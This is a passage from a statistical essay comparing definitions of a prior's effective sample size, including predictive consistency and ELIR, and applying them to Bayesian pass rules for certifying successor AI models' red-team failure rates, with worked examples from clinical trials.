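The idea of treating a prior as the result of imaginary trials is older than the Morita method. *Prior sample size extensions for assessing prior impact and prior–likelihood discordance* (Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae, 2021) credits Bertrand Clarke, who in 1996 proposed looking for the data that a prior implicitly contains. Clarke started from a reference prior, which is meant to add as little information as possible and, for a single failure rate, is Jeffreys' prior. He then searched for the data set that would turn the reference prior into a posterior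 as close as possible to the prior being assessed. He measured closeness by relative entropy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The size of that data set is the prior's sample size.

For a Beta prior the match is exact. If the starting point is Jeffreys' prior, Beta(½,½), an evaluator who holds Beta(2,98) is reasoning as if 99 trials had produced 1.5 failures. With the flat prior as the starting point, the implicit data are one failure in 98 trials, and with the nearly empty prior of the Morita method, they are almost exactly two failures in 100 trials. The choice of starting point makes little difference to the number of trials, but it can move the implied failure rate from 1.0% to 2.0%, which might change the verdict of an evaluator with a 1% limit. Clarke's version has the advantage of showing the imaginary results as well as their number, so a reviewer can ask whether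 anyone has seen data like that.

In *Information conversion, effective samples, and parameter size*, Lin, Pittman and Clarke (2007) extended the search to dependent observations by finding the size of the independent sample that carries the same information. Attempts in a red-team archive are also dependent when many of them are rewordings of a few prompts.

### Where the definitions agree

For Beta priors, the four formulas often agree closely, but they can disagree when failure counts are small. The values in the table are computed on the probability scale.

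| Prior | a+b | Variance ratio | Precision ratio | Morita-Thall-Müller | Pennello-Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(3,7) | 10 | 10 | 8.7 | 10 | 8 |
| Beta(20,1980) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,903 | 2,000 | 1,998 |
| Beta(2,98) | 100 | 100 | 52 | 100 | 98 |
| Beta(1,201) | 202 | 202 | 0 | 202 | 0 |

The variance ratio is exact because the average of p(1−p) under a Beta prior is always a+b times the prior's variance. The precision ratio instead averages 1/(p(1−p)), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. Under Beta(2,98) this average is about twice the value of 1/(p(1−p)) at the prior mean, and under Beta(1,201) it is infinite, so the ESS is zero. Neuenschwander and colleagues note that the precision ratio comes close to the standard answer except when the prior's first parameter is very small. That exception may matter little in clinical data, but it is the usual case in safety testing,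 because the first parameter counts failures and a good predecessor has hardly any. The Pennello-Thompson form also gives zero for Beta(1,201), because the prior's mode is at p = 0, where a single trial would carry infinite information.

On the log-odds scale, the curvature of a Beta prior is (a+b) × p(1−p), and the information in one trial is p(1−p). Their ratio is a+b at every point, so the Pennello-Thompson form becomes exact, even for Beta(1,201). The spread-based formulas, however, do not match a+b on this scale. For Beta(2,98), switching from the probability scale to log-odds raises the variance ratio from 100 to 153 and the precision ratio from 52 to 79.

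### Heavy tails and flat tops

Outside the Beta family, the gap between spread and curvature can be much larger. Neuenschwander and colleagues took normally distributed measurements with a variance of 100 and gave their mean a Student-t prior with a scale of 1. The Student-t is a bell-shaped distribution with heavier tails than the normal, and the fewer its degrees of freedom, the heavier its tails. Analysts choose it when they want the prior to have less influence if the new data contradict it. A normal prior with the same scale would have an ESS of 100.

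| Degrees of freedom | Variance and precision ratio | Morita-Thall-Müller and Pennello-Thompson |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 | 133 |
| 5 | 60 | 120 |
| 10 | 80 | 110 |
| 50 | 96 | 102 |

With 3 degrees of freedom, the definitions differ by a factor of four. The outermost 5% of this prior's probability supplies about 58% of its variance, compared with 28% for a normal distribution, so a small chance of extreme values cuts the variance ratio to a third of the normal prior's 100. The Morita method ignores the tails and uses only the curvature at the centre, where the t distribution is slightly more sharply peaked than the normal. An analyst who replaces a normal prior with a heavy-tailed one out of caution would therefore see the reported ESS rise from 100 to 133. For that reason alone, a reviewer shouldn't rely on curvature at the centre to judge a heavy-tailed prior. The variance ratio correctly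 falls, though it may fall too far. The predictively consistent measure that Neuenschwander and colleagues propose gives 67.

Mixtures cause the opposite failure. Suppose the prior is an equal mixture of two normal distributions, centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 2. For measurements with a variance of 100, each component alone is worth 25 observations. The mixture has a larger variance than either component, which lowers the variance ratio to 12.5. The two peaks merge into a flat top, so the curvature at the mean is exactly zero, and so is the Morita ESS. The prior still contains information, since it makes values above 10 or below −10 very unlikely, and the consistent measure gives 13.7. If the centres were slightly further apart, the curvature at the mean would be negative, and the search over sample sizes would still stop at zero.

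AI evaluators would encounter mixtures both in the robust prior and in an ordinary MAP prior, which the usual software represents as a mixture of Beta distributions. In the secukinumab trial, where the prior summarised eight earlier placebo groups, Neuenschwander and colleagues approximated the MAP prior with one, two and three Beta distributions. The approximations had almost the same mean and standard deviation, and the variance ratio gave an effective sample size of 26 for all three. The Morita method gave 26, 57 and 91 respectively.

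These three numbers describe one clinical belief. The three-part approximation includes a narrow component, Beta(36,110), with 34% of the weight, where the two-part approximation has a broader one. The narrow component sharpens the peak without changing the overall spread much, and a method based only on the peak counts that sharpness as extra patients. *Effective Sample Size for a Conjugate Prior*, part of the documentation for RBesT, a widely used package for these priors, describes the Morita method as liberal and potentially very optimistic for mixtures with many components. RBesT applies the method at the mode. It also offers a conservative alternative, which matches the mean and variance to a single Beta distribution.

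That ordering doesn't hold for every prior. In one example from Neuenschwander and colleagues, for waiting times with a Weibull prior (a flexible distribution for positive quantities), the effective sample size is 84 by the variance ratio, 79 by the precision ratio, 77 by the Morita method and 110 by the Pennello-Thompson form. The Morita method gives the lowest figure here, and the Pennello-Thompson form, supposedly a simpler version of it, gives the highest. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the choice of definition by assuming that one of them always gives a high figure.

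### Four answers for one prior at a 1% failure rate

When failures are rare, even a prior with no heavy tails or second peak gives different effective sample sizes under different definitions. One example is the prior from three earlier generations with unlimited trials and τ = 0.5. It is a normal distribution for the successor's log-odds, with a variance of 1/3 and a median failure rate of 1%, and it gives 95% probability to failure rates between 0.32% and 3.0%.

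The prior's precision on the log-odds scale is 3, but the number of trials needed to supply that much information depends on the true rate. One trial supplies about 0.029 units of information if the rate is 3.0%, so matching the prior takes about 100 trials. If the rate is 0.32%, one trial supplies about 0.0032 units, and matching the prior takes about 930 trials. Any single ESS has to reduce this range to one number.

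Evaluating both quantities at the centre gives the original figure of 303. The Morita and Pennello-Thompson definitions agree here because a normal prior's mean and mode are equal.

The variance ratio uses the average of 1/(p(1−p)). In terms of the log-odds θ, this expression equals 2 + e^θ + e^(−θ). For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, the average of e^(−θ) is e^(−μ+v/2). Since e^(−μ) is 99 and e^(v/2) is 1.181, the last term averages 117 and the whole expression averages 119. Dividing by the variance of 1/3 gives 357 trials. This average gives more weight to low failure rates, where each trial carries little information and the prior is worth many trials.

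The precision ratio uses the average of p(1−p) itself, which is 0.01155 by numerical integration. The ESS is therefore 3/0.01155, or about 260. This average gives more weight to high failure rates, where each trial provides more information.

Finally, the analyst could express the same belief as a distribution for the failure rate p. Its mean is 1.17% and its variance is 0.0000521. The variance ratio on this scale is 0.01155/0.0000521, or about 222. The Beta distribution with the same mean and variance is roughly Beta(2.6, 219), whose parameters also sum to about 222. This ratio is lower because the probability scale stretches the upper tail. A rate of 3.0% is two percentage points above the median, while 0.32% is less than one point below it, so the high rates account for most of the variance.

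How far apart the answers lie depends on how much the analyst thinks generations differ. With three generations, unlimited old trials and a median rate of 1% throughout, the definitions give:

| Definition | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance ratio, probability scale | 1,120 | 222 | 25 |
| Precision ratio, log-odds scale | 1,166 | 260 | 43 |
| Curvature at the centre, log-odds scale | 1,212 | 303 | 76 |
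| Variance ratio, log-odds scale | 1,263 | 357 | 146 |

At τ = 0.25 the highest figure is 13% above the lowest, because the prior covers a narrow range of rates and the information in a trial hardly varies across that range. At τ = 1 the highest is almost six times the lowest. The definitions therefore differ most for evaluators with the least knowledge of how much models change between generations.

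Software can hide this disagreement. Roever's *Effective sample size (ESS)* documents an R function that offers these definitions as options and lets the user enter the information in one trial either as a constant or as a formula that depends on the rate. In the worked example, which again uses the secukinumab placebo groups, the choice barely matters. The default definition gives 45.7 patients with a constant and 43.4 with the formula, because response rates are around 25%, where p(1−p) changes slowly. At a failure rate of 1%, entering a constant would make every log-odds figure in the τ = 0.5 column 303, and the user might take this agreement as evidence that the number is reliable.

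### What the range means for a test budget

With a flat prior, the successor needs 298 clean trials to pass the 1% rule. Suppose the developer proposes subtracting the prior's ESS from that number. At τ = 0.5, the variance ratio on the probability scale leaves 76 trials to run, and the precision ratio leaves 38. Curvature at the centre and the variance ratio on the log-odds scale leave none. The choice of formula therefore determines whether anyone tests the new model at all, even though the evidence and beliefs are the same in every case. At $300 a run, crediting 357 trials instead of 222 eliminates those 76 trials and saves about $23,000 for each version, so the developer has a reason to prefer the larger figure. An evaluator who plans to give credit this way should at least write the definition and the scale into the test plan before anyone computes the ESS.

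Reimherr and colleagues warn that a numerical measure of a prior's strength can do more harm than a qualitative one, because it seems precise whether or not it is valid. An ESS can be checked against the number of clean trials that the successor needs to pass. Bayes' rule uses the whole prior, not its ESS, so that number is the same under every definition. For this prior it is about 390, compared with 298 for a flat prior. The old results put the successor's most likely failure rates close to the 1% limit, with an even chance that the true rate is above it, so it takes a long clean run to move 95% of the probability below the limit. An evaluator who subtracted the ESS from the flat-prior requirement would stop after at most 76 trials.

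## Predictive consistency and the definition that satisfies it

With three earlier generations of models and τ = 0.5, the prior for a successor is worth 222, 260, 303 or 357 trials, depending on the formula. Neuenschwander and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the journal *Biometrics* in 2020, proposed a test for choosing between such formulas. If a prior is worth m trials and the evaluator then runs N more, the posterior should on average be worth m + N. They call this requirement predictive consistency:

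average ESS of the posterior after N trials = ESS of the prior + N.

The average is over the results that the prior predicts. To estimate it, an analyst draws a failure rate from the prior, simulates N trials at that rate, computes the posterior and its ESS, and repeats this many times.

The argument for the requirement is that an ESS is a number of trials, so each trial the evaluator runs should count as one. Suppose a formula gives a prior an ESS of 133. After ten new trials, the total should be 143. If the same formula gives the posterior an ESS of only 120 on average, the total is 23 trials short. The new results can't explain the gap, because the evaluator could have found it by simulation before running any trials. A Beta prior with the a+b count always meets the requirement, since each trial adds exactly one to the sum.

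The requirement concerns only the average because some results leave an analyst less certain than others. This is familiar from robust priors. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) uses the new definition to calculate the ESS of control groups from past animal experiments, and observes that the posterior ESS falls as the conflict between the prior and the new data grows.

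*Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* obtains two of its three ESS measures by computing the posterior ESS and subtracting the number of new patients. If the ESS formula is inconsistent, the credit this gives to the old data depends on how many new patients the study enrolled.

### Dividing first and averaging afterwards

The definition that Neuenschwander and colleagues propose is the expected local-information-ratio (ELIR) ESS. Like the curvature-based definitions, it uses J(θ), the curvature of the log prior density, and I(θ), the Fisher information in one trial. But it divides one by the other at every possible value of θ and then averages the ratios over the prior:

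ESS(ELIR) = E[J(θ)/I(θ)].

At each value of θ, the ratio is the number of trials that would supply as much curvature as the prior has at that value. For the three-generation prior, which is normal on the log-odds scale, the ratio rises from about 100 at a failure rate of 3.0% to about 930 at 0.32%. ELIR is the average of this ratio over all failure rates, weighted by the prior, and equals 357. Failure rates below 1% have half the prior probability but contribute more than 70% of the average.

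The variance ratio on the log-odds scale also gives 357. The two formulas give the same answer for any prior that is normal on that scale, because its curvature is one over its variance everywhere. Their answers differ once new results arrive, because the posterior is no longer exactly normal.

ELIR, the consistent definition, gives the highest of the four figures in this example, and also when τ = 0.25 and τ = 1. An evaluator who switches to ELIR from one of the other formulas should not expect a smaller credit, even though the manual page for RBesT's *ess* function describes ELIR estimates as neither conservative nor liberal.

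### The proof

D(θ) denotes the curvature that the N new results contribute, which is the negative second derivative of their log probability. The proof has five steps.

1. The log posterior density is the log prior density plus the log probability of the results, plus a constant. Curvatures add, so the posterior has curvature J(θ) + D(θ).
2. The posterior's ELIR is therefore the average of [J(θ) + D(θ)]/I(θ) over the posterior.
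3. Now average this over the results that the prior predicts. Drawing results from the prior's predictions, and then θ from the posterior, produces the same pairs with the same probabilities as drawing θ from the prior and then results at that θ. The analyst can therefore switch to the other order.
4. For a fixed θ, the average of D(θ) is N × I(θ), because Fisher information is by definition the average curvature that one trial contributes.
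5. The ratio becomes [J(θ) + N × I(θ)]/I(θ), or J(θ)/I(θ) + N. Its average over the prior is ESS(ELIR) + N.

The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the prior except that the averages exist. It works for heavy-tailed priors and mixtures, and for any planned N.

Step 3 averages over predicted results, and it requires the prior to correctly describe the distribution that the successor's failure rate is drawn from. If the developer has changed the training method and the new rate lies far in the tail of the prior, the identity still holds mathematically, but it describes tests of hypothetical successors that resemble the old models.

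For failure counts, we can calculate how far a real test can depart from the average. On the log-odds scale, D(θ) equals N × p(1−p) whatever the results are, so the posterior ELIR minus N is the average of J(θ)/I(θ) over the posterior instead of the prior. If a long test puts the successor's failure rate near 3.0%, the three-generation prior is worth about 100 trials. If the test puts the rate near 0.32%, it is worth about 930. The figure of 357 is a forecast that averages over such outcomes.

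### 10,000 simulations per case

Neuenschwander and colleagues also checked the definitions by simulation. For each combination of prior, definition and N, they generated 10,000 data sets from the prior's predictions, computed the posterior ESS for each, took the mean and subtracted N. For a consistent definition, the result should always equal the prior ESS. The table shows the results for normally distributed measurements with variance 100 and a Student-t prior with scale 1 and 3 degrees of freedom.

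| Definition | Prior ESS | Posterior ESS minus N, N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance ratio | 33 | 48 | 62 | 67 |
| Morita-Thall-Müller | 133 | 110 | 83 | 70 |
| Pennello-Thompson | 133 | 125 | 87 | 70 |
| ELIR | 67 | 67 | 67 | 68 |

ELIR stays at 67 to 68, and the difference of one is simulation noise, since the exact value is 100 × 4/6. Under the variance ratio, the prior apparently grows from 33 observations to 67 after 1,000 real ones arrive, because its heavy tails inflate its variance until the new data rule them out. The Morita-Thall-Müller figure falls by almost half. It measures curvature at the centre of the prior, where the density is most sharply peaked, but the data usually move the posterior to a point where the prior is less curved. The curvature is negative more than 1.73 units from the centre, a region with 18% of the prior probability.

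All the definitions in this table end up near 67. With many observations, the posterior is close to normal whatever the prior was, and the formulas agree for a normal distribution. The prior then affects the result only through its curvature near the true value, and ELIR measures the average of that curvature over the prior. With 2 degrees of freedom, the prior has no finite variance, so the variance ratio cannot assign it any ESS at the start, but the simulated differences under that formula rise from 36 to 59, close to ELIR's 60.

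Neuenschwander and colleagues remark that every method seems to converge on the ELIR value for large N. Their other example, which simulates waiting times with a Weibull prior whose ELIR is 8, supports this less well. After 1,000 observations, the variance ratio gave a difference of 10, the Morita method 9.9 and the precision ratio 6.2. The discrepancies are small, but they don't look like noise, because for waiting times the variance ratio ends up about two units above ELIR however much data the analyst collects.

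ELIR also gives a sensible value for the flat-topped mixture of two normal distributions, for which the Morita method gives an ESS of zero. The curvature is zero at the midpoint and rises on both sides towards 1/4, the curvature of a single component, which on its own would have an ESS of 25. Averaged over the prior, the curvature is about 55% of 1/4, so ELIR is 13.7 rather than 25.

The secukinumab prior is a more realistic test. ELIR is 26 patients when the prior is approximated by one Beta distribution, 36 with a mixture of two and 38 with a mixture of three. Going from two distributions to three hardly changes the prior, and it adds only two patients under ELIR, compared with an increase of 34 under the Morita method. The increase from 26 to 36 is larger, but the single Beta distribution was also a poorer fit.

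### A record with no failures

In safety testing a good predecessor often has no failures at all, and for such a record ELIR depends on the scale. On the probability scale, the ratio J/I for a Beta(a,b) prior is

(a−1)(1−p)/p + (b−1)p/(1−p).

If a and b are both above 1, the first term averages b and the second averages a, so ELIR is a+b, the standard answer. For Beta(1,201), the flat prior plus 200 clean predecessor trials, a−1 is zero, so the first term vanishes. The second averages 1, so ELIR is 1. On the log-odds scale, the ratio is a+b at every failure rate, so ELIR for the same prior is 202.

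Neuenschwander and colleagues themselves report the value of 1 and call it somewhat surprising. Both values satisfy the criterion, so it does not rule out the value of 1.

On the log-odds scale this is immediate, because the parameters of the posterior always add up to 202 + N. On the probability scale there are two cases. If the successor fails at least once in N trials, the posterior's first parameter is above 1 and ELIR is 202 + N. If it never fails, the posterior is Beta(1, 201+N) and ELIR is still 1. Under a Beta(1,b) prior, the probability of N clean trials is b/(b+N), which here is 201/(201+N). The average posterior ESS is then

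[201/(201+N)] × 1 + [N/(201+N)] × (202+N) = (201 + 202N + N²)/(201+N) = 1 + N,

since the numerator is (1+N)(201+N). The prior ESS was 1, so the criterion holds exactly for every N.

The probability-scale version meets the criterion but gives absurd results. With this prior, the successor needs 98 clean trials to satisfy the 1% rule and has a 67% chance of producing them. If it does, the ELIR value of the complete evidence, 200 old clean trials and 98 new ones, is a single trial. If it fails even once, the value is 300 trials. The average is 99, as the criterion requires, but neither possible value is anywhere near that.

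The cause is a boundary effect at a failure rate of zero. Raising the first parameter, a, from 1 to 1.01 brings ELIR back to 202. About 92% of that total comes from failure rates below one in a million, which have a prior probability of about 0.02%. They dominate the average because the density curves so sharply there. At exactly a = 1 this contribution disappears, and ELIR drops by 201.

That missing amount equals the height of the prior density at p = 0. N clean trials raise this height from 201 to 201 + N, and any failure reduces it to zero, so the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still 201. This is why the criterion cannot detect the loss. The height measures optimism about the successor, and the probability-scale formula subtracts it from the ESS.

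ELIR on the probability scale has no finite value when a < 1. For example, an evaluator who starts from Jeffreys' prior, Beta(½,½), and adds the predecessor's 200 clean trials has Beta(½,200½). Here a−1 is negative and the average of (1−p)/p is infinite, and both remain true after 200,000 clean trials. On the log-odds scale, the ELIR of Beta(½,200½) is 201 trials.

In *ELIR ESS computation*, Chiam97430 (2024), a user of the RBesT software, reported this problem with four studies of 30 patients each, which had 2, 18, 0 and 2 responders. ELIR came out at −1.4 or 3.5, depending only on the random seed. The package's maintainer traced the problem to the boundary and repeated the calculation on the log-odds scale, where the two seeds gave 10.3 and 9.3. In the maintainer's test case, the largest component of the fitted mixture had a first parameter of 1.00 with one seed and 1.02 with the other,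 and the probability-scale formula is least stable near these values.

Version 1.8-0 of RBesT, released in January 2025, made the calculation more stable and added an optional ESS on the log-odds scale. By default, the source code in *R/mixess.R* still computes a Beta prior's ESS on the probability scale, and it stops with an error if any parameter is below 1. Since July 2023, RBesT has avoided that error by keeping the parameters of fitted Beta distributions above 1 by default. That is questionable for an archive of nearly perfect safety records because it forces the density of the fitted prior to fall to zero at p = 0. The restriction was introduced for the ESS, but it also affects the prior that the evaluator then uses.

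### What else the criterion allows

The RBesT manual calls ELIR "the only ESS which fulfills predictive consistency". That is a fair description for mixture priors among the package's three methods, but it is false as a general claim, even away from the boundary.

If a function h of the failure rate has a finite average under the prior, then its average under the posterior, averaged over all the results that the prior predicts, equals its average under the prior. New data are therefore not expected to raise or lower the average of h, so adding that average to a consistent ESS produces another consistent ESS. For example, adding a constant 50 would raise the ESS of Beta(2,98) from 100 to 150, and adding 1,000 times the mean failure rate would raise it to 120.

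Nobody would propose those formulas, but an ordinary change of scale can have the same effect. Statisticians sometimes replace a rate p by 2 arcsin(√p), because one trial then provides exactly one unit of information whatever the true rate. The proof applies on this scale too, but the ELIR of Beta(2,98) is 124 here, compared with 100 on both the probability and log-odds scales. The extra 24 is the prior average of 1/(4p(1−p)) − 1, which is a function of the failure rate and so another example of h. The ELIR of the three-generation prior rises from 357 to 386, and for Beta(1,201) the average is infinite.

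A second requirement, that the ESS of every Beta prior equal a+b, narrows the choice of definition. It rules out adding the average of any nonzero function h, because only a function that is zero everywhere averages zero under every Beta distribution. The arcsine version fails this requirement, as does the probability-scale version when a is 1 or less. ELIR on the log-odds scale meets it for all Beta priors, including those based on records without failures, and remains predictively consistent for priors outside the Beta family. This is a good reason to prefer log-odds ELIR for attack success rates, but it depends on both requirements, and a+b was already the accepted answer before predictive consistency was formulated as a criterion.

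An evaluator who reports an ELIR should therefore also name the scale, because the ELIR for a predecessor with no failures could be 1 or 202 depending on the scale. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials*, a review of how medical researchers use such priors, calls it essential to report the ESS method, especially for mixtures.

### The discussion in *Biometrics*

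*Biometrics* printed the 2020 paper together with several responses. In one of them, *Discussion on “Predictively consistent prior effective sample sizes”*, Rosner and Müller (2020) asked why anyone would care about the ESS of a Bayesian model and what motivates reporting it. Müller had also co-developed the Morita-Thall-Müller definition, which the original paper had found inconsistent.

The choice of definition depends on what the figure is for. Someone who wants to warn a committee that its prior is strong needs only a rough figure, and the difference between 303 and 357 trials hardly matters. Someone who keeps a running total of old and new evidence benefits from predictive consistency, because without it the total changes for reasons unrelated to the data. A developer who wants to shorten a test needs an assurance about the pass decision, which predictive consistency does not provide.

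In their response, Biswas and Angers (2020) extended the approach to trials that record two yes-or-no outcomes for each patient, whether the drug worked and whether it was toxic. Kaizer and Kittelson (2020) also responded, and Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2020) replied to the discussion.

### More than one unknown

The original proof covers a single unknown rate, and Neuenschwander and colleagues left the case of several parameters to further research. Evaluators would often need to handle several parameters. For example, a successor may have one attack success rate for jailbreaks and another for instructions hidden in web pages, and the two rates may appear correlated in the earlier models' results.

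*Bayesian leveraging of historical control data for a clinical trial* (2019) divides the follow-up period of a clinical trial into intervals, each with its own event rate, computes an ELIR for the logarithm of each rate, and adds the ELIRs to get the total number of events that the prior is worth. An evaluator could treat attack categories in the same way, but the total would give little information about any single category. Separate calculations also ignore any information the prior contains about the categories jointly.

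*What is your Prior Worth?* (Arena, Waldorp and Marsman, 2026) considers Gaussian graphical models, where the aim of the analysis is to learn the joint structure. Such a model describes a set of normally distributed variables as a network, with a link between two variables if they remain correlated after the analyst accounts for all the others. Psychologists use these networks to study how symptoms relate to one another. The unknown is a matrix with one entry for each variable and each pair of variables, so ten variables give 55 unknown numbers.

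The standard prior for this matrix is the Wishart distribution. It has a parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, that works like a+b in a Beta prior, since each new observation raises it by exactly one. When the prior comes from an earlier study, Arena and colleagues set ν equal to the number of people in that study. They then adapt five definitions of ESS to the matrix, reducing the ratio of two information matrices to one number by means of determinants. With k variables, they obtain:

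| Definition | ESS of a Wishart prior | Predictively consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Morita-Thall-Müller | ν − 1 | exactly |
| Pennello-Thompson | ν − k − 1 | exactly |
| ELIR | ν − k − 1 | exactly |
| Variance ratio | more than ν | only as ν becomes large |
| Precision ratio | less than ν | only as ν becomes large |

Three of the definitions are exactly consistent because they have the form "ν minus a constant". N new observations raise ν by N, so they raise the effective sample size by N whatever the constant is. The criterion therefore can't be used to choose the constant.

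The choice of constant can matter a great deal when the earlier study is small. With ten variables and an earlier study of 100 people, the Morita method gives an ESS of 99 and ELIR gives 89. With only 12 people, the Morita method gives 11 and ELIR gives 1. That difference is serious for anyone planning a study, and predictive consistency does not settle which value to use.

The same thing happens with a single unknown in an example from the 2020 paper. For waiting times with a Gamma prior of shape 9, the variance ratio gives an ESS of 10, the Morita method gives 9, and both ELIR and the Pennello-Thompson form give 8. Each new waiting time adds one to the shape, so all four formulas are exactly consistent. The criterion distinguishes between them only for priors outside the conjugate family, such as the Weibull and Student-t priors in the simulations.

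The criterion leaves a constant open. For failure rates, the a+b convention supplies it, but there is no equally settled convention for networks of variables, where the unknown is a matrix. Arena and colleagues point out that even ν may overstate or understate what the prior is worth, because the matrix's unknown entries depend on one another.

It is also unclear how far the consistency result extends beyond conjugate priors. The one-parameter proof can factor N out of the average because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The determinant of a sum is not generally the sum of the determinants, so the determinant version of ELIR has no such general guarantee. Arena and colleagues leave mixture priors to future work, but an evaluator would have a mixture prior after adding a stated chance that the old record is irrelevant.

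They use the ESS to find out how much new data a study needs to keep the old study from dominating the conclusions, whereas a developer would use it to shorten a test. In an example with ten variables and a prior study of 100 people, a new study needs 117 observations for a 99% chance that the data as a whole carry more information than the prior, and 148 for the same chance that they do so for every link separately.

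## The view that a prior's worth depends on the new results

Suppose the predecessor failed two of its 200 trials. Adding that record to a flat prior gives a Beta(3,199) prior for the successor, with an ESS of 202 by the standard a+b count. The count stays at 202 whether the successor then fails none of its trials or one in twenty. But the prior makes the estimate of the successor's failure rate more accurate if it is centred near the true rate, and pulls the estimate away from the truth if it is centred far from that rate.

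Jones, Trangucci and Chen (2020), in *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact*, therefore distinguish how much information a prior contains from how it affects the analysis at hand. Definitions computed before the data are seen measure only the information. Three groups of statisticians have proposed measures of the effect, and these can give conflicting results about whether a prior helped.

### Matching the error of the estimate

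Reimherr and colleagues judge a prior by the error in the posterior it produces. For a given true value, they add the posterior variance to the squared distance between the posterior mean and the truth, then average the sum over possible data sets of k observations. They calculate this average error for the prior under study and for a baseline prior, usually a flat or reference prior. The prior's worth, M, is the number of extra observations the baseline analysis needs to match the average error under the studied prior. M is negative if the baseline analysis needs fewer than k observations to match it.

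For normally distributed measurements and a flat baseline, their result can be written as

M = 2(m+k)² / [2k + m(1+Δ²)] − k,

where m is the prior's nominal ESS and Δ is the distance from the prior mean to the truth, in prior standard deviations. M equals m only when Δ is 1. This makes sense if the prior comes from m real observations, because their average would typically miss the truth by about one standard deviation. A prior that lands exactly on the truth is lucky, and is worth between 1.5 and 2 times its nominal size.

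A prior's worth also depends on the amount of new data. A prior with a nominal ESS of 50 that lies two standard deviations from the truth is worth about 7 observations when k is 50, −8 when k is 200 and −20 when k is 1,000. With little new data, even a misplaced prior reduces the error because it makes a noisy estimate less variable. With more data, the estimate would vary little even without the prior, so the prior only biases it.

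Reimherr and colleagues applied their method to data from 55 patients, 18 of whom had a form of lupus that affects the kidneys. They related the disease to a difference in antibody levels, using a prior that other statisticians had recommended as weakly informative. The prior was worth between two and six patients when measured against a baseline prior 4,000 times as wide, so the description "weakly informative" had a number to support it.

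Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo (2020), in *Quantification of prior impact in terms of effective current sample size*, adapted this approach to clinical trials. Their effective current sample size (ECSS) is the number of observations, out of a planned k, that investigators could leave out if they replaced a vague baseline prior with the informative prior, without increasing the expected squared error of the posterior mean. A negative ECSS means that they would have to add observations to make up for the informative prior.

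One of their settings has normal measurements, a prior with a nominal ESS of 50 and a plan for 200 observations. For that setting the two definitions give:

| Distance from prior mean to truth | M (Reimherr and colleagues) | ECSS (Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 78 | 150 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | −8 | −50 |

The ECSS varies more because it leaves out the posterior variance, which the prior reduces whatever the true value is. Under both measures, the same prior can reduce or increase the number of observations needed. Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo call the increase a "loss of information", and they focus especially on robust mixtures, power priors and commensurate priors.

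### A measure that rises with conflict

Jones and colleagues keep the observed data fixed instead of averaging over data sets. They simulate future observations from the current posterior and record how many must be added to the analysis with the baseline prior to bring its posterior as close as possible to the one from the informative prior. They measure closeness by the 2-Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They also try adding observations to the informative analysis, and if that gives the closer match, they record the number as negative. The average of these numbers over many simulations is the mean observed prior effective sample size (mOPESS).

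Their first example combines 20 normal measurements with a prior whose nominal ESS is 10. The mOPESS is about 10.5 when the data agree with the prior and 14.5 when they lie far from it. A second example uses a Beta(5,5) prior for a proportion and a flat baseline, which gives a nominal ESS of 8. With 20 observations, the mOPESS is about 7.5 if the observed proportion is 50%, equal to the prior mean, and about 12 if it is 10%.

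The mOPESS reflects how far the prior moved the conclusion. A prior that contradicts the data moves it further, so conflict raises the mOPESS, whereas it lowers M and the ECSS. Jones and colleagues object to using negative values to signal conflict, since some disagreement between prior and data is always present. In their measure, a negative value means that the prior had less influence than the baseline.

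They also describe the mOPESS as the sampling effort that the prior saves, which is a risky reading for certification. The simulated observations come from a posterior that already includes the prior, so the 14.5 observations are what someone without the prior would need to reach the same conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is correct. An evaluator who subtracted the mOPESS from the planned number of trials would often give the most credit to the old results that the new ones contradict most. The mOPESS works better as a warning that the verdict depends heavily on the old results.

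### A prior worth minus 11 trials

The Beta(3,199) prior shows how a prior's worth can be negative in a safety test. *Enhancing interpretability for Bayesian basket trial designs by effective sample size* gives a general method, which is to match the posterior from the informative prior to one from a vague prior with a different number of observations, using any suitable distance. The illustration below uses the difference in variance, one of the distances the paper lists, because it keeps the arithmetic short. It is not the exact measure used in any of these papers.

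Suppose the successor completes 298 clean trials. Under the prior, the expected number of failures was about four and the probability of a clean run was only 6.5%, so this is a prior-data conflict, though a favorable one. The posterior is Beta(3,497), with a variance of 0.0000119. A flat prior would have given Beta(1,299), with a variance of 0.0000110, so adding the 200 old trials made the posterior wider. Starting from the flat prior, about 287 clean trials would give the same variance as Beta(3,497), so by this measure the prior was worth 287 − 298, or about −11 trials.

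The variance of a Beta distribution is its mean times one minus its mean, divided by a+b+1. The old record raises a+b from 300 to 500, which alone would narrow the posterior. But its two failures also raise the posterior mean from 0.33% to 0.60%, which has a slightly larger effect on the variance, so the posterior widens.

This result depends on the scale. On the log-odds scale, the posterior variance is about 0.40 with the old record and 1.65 with the flat prior. No number of clean trials could bring the flat-prior variance below 1.64, so on this scale the old record seems worth more than any number of them. Reimherr and colleagues acknowledge that their measure also changes with the scale, and advise using the scale on which the analyst wants to make estimates.

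A pass rule avoids this difficulty because whether a rate is below 1% doesn't depend on the scale used to express it. Wang, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *Effective sample size estimation based on concordance between p-value and posterior probability*, propose an ESS based on such a decision. In large samples, the p-value of a one-sided test is approximately the posterior probability of the null hypothesis under a noninformative prior. They use this link to find the change in sample size that would affect the test as much as the prior does, so they don't need to choose a baseline prior. In their simulations, three normal priors, each with a nominal ESS of 20, had ESSs of 17, 13 and −79 when the prior mean was 0, 0.1 and 0.5 measurement standard deviations from the truth. Their formula gives 17, 13 and −67 for 100 measurements, so simulation noise may account for part of the −79.

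The same idea applies to the 1% limit. After 298 clean trials, the successor passes under a flat prior. Under the Beta(3,199) prior, the probability that its rate is below 1% is 87.6%, so it doesn't pass. An evaluator with a flat prior would reach 87.6% after about 207 clean trials, so for this decision the old record was worth about −91 trials.

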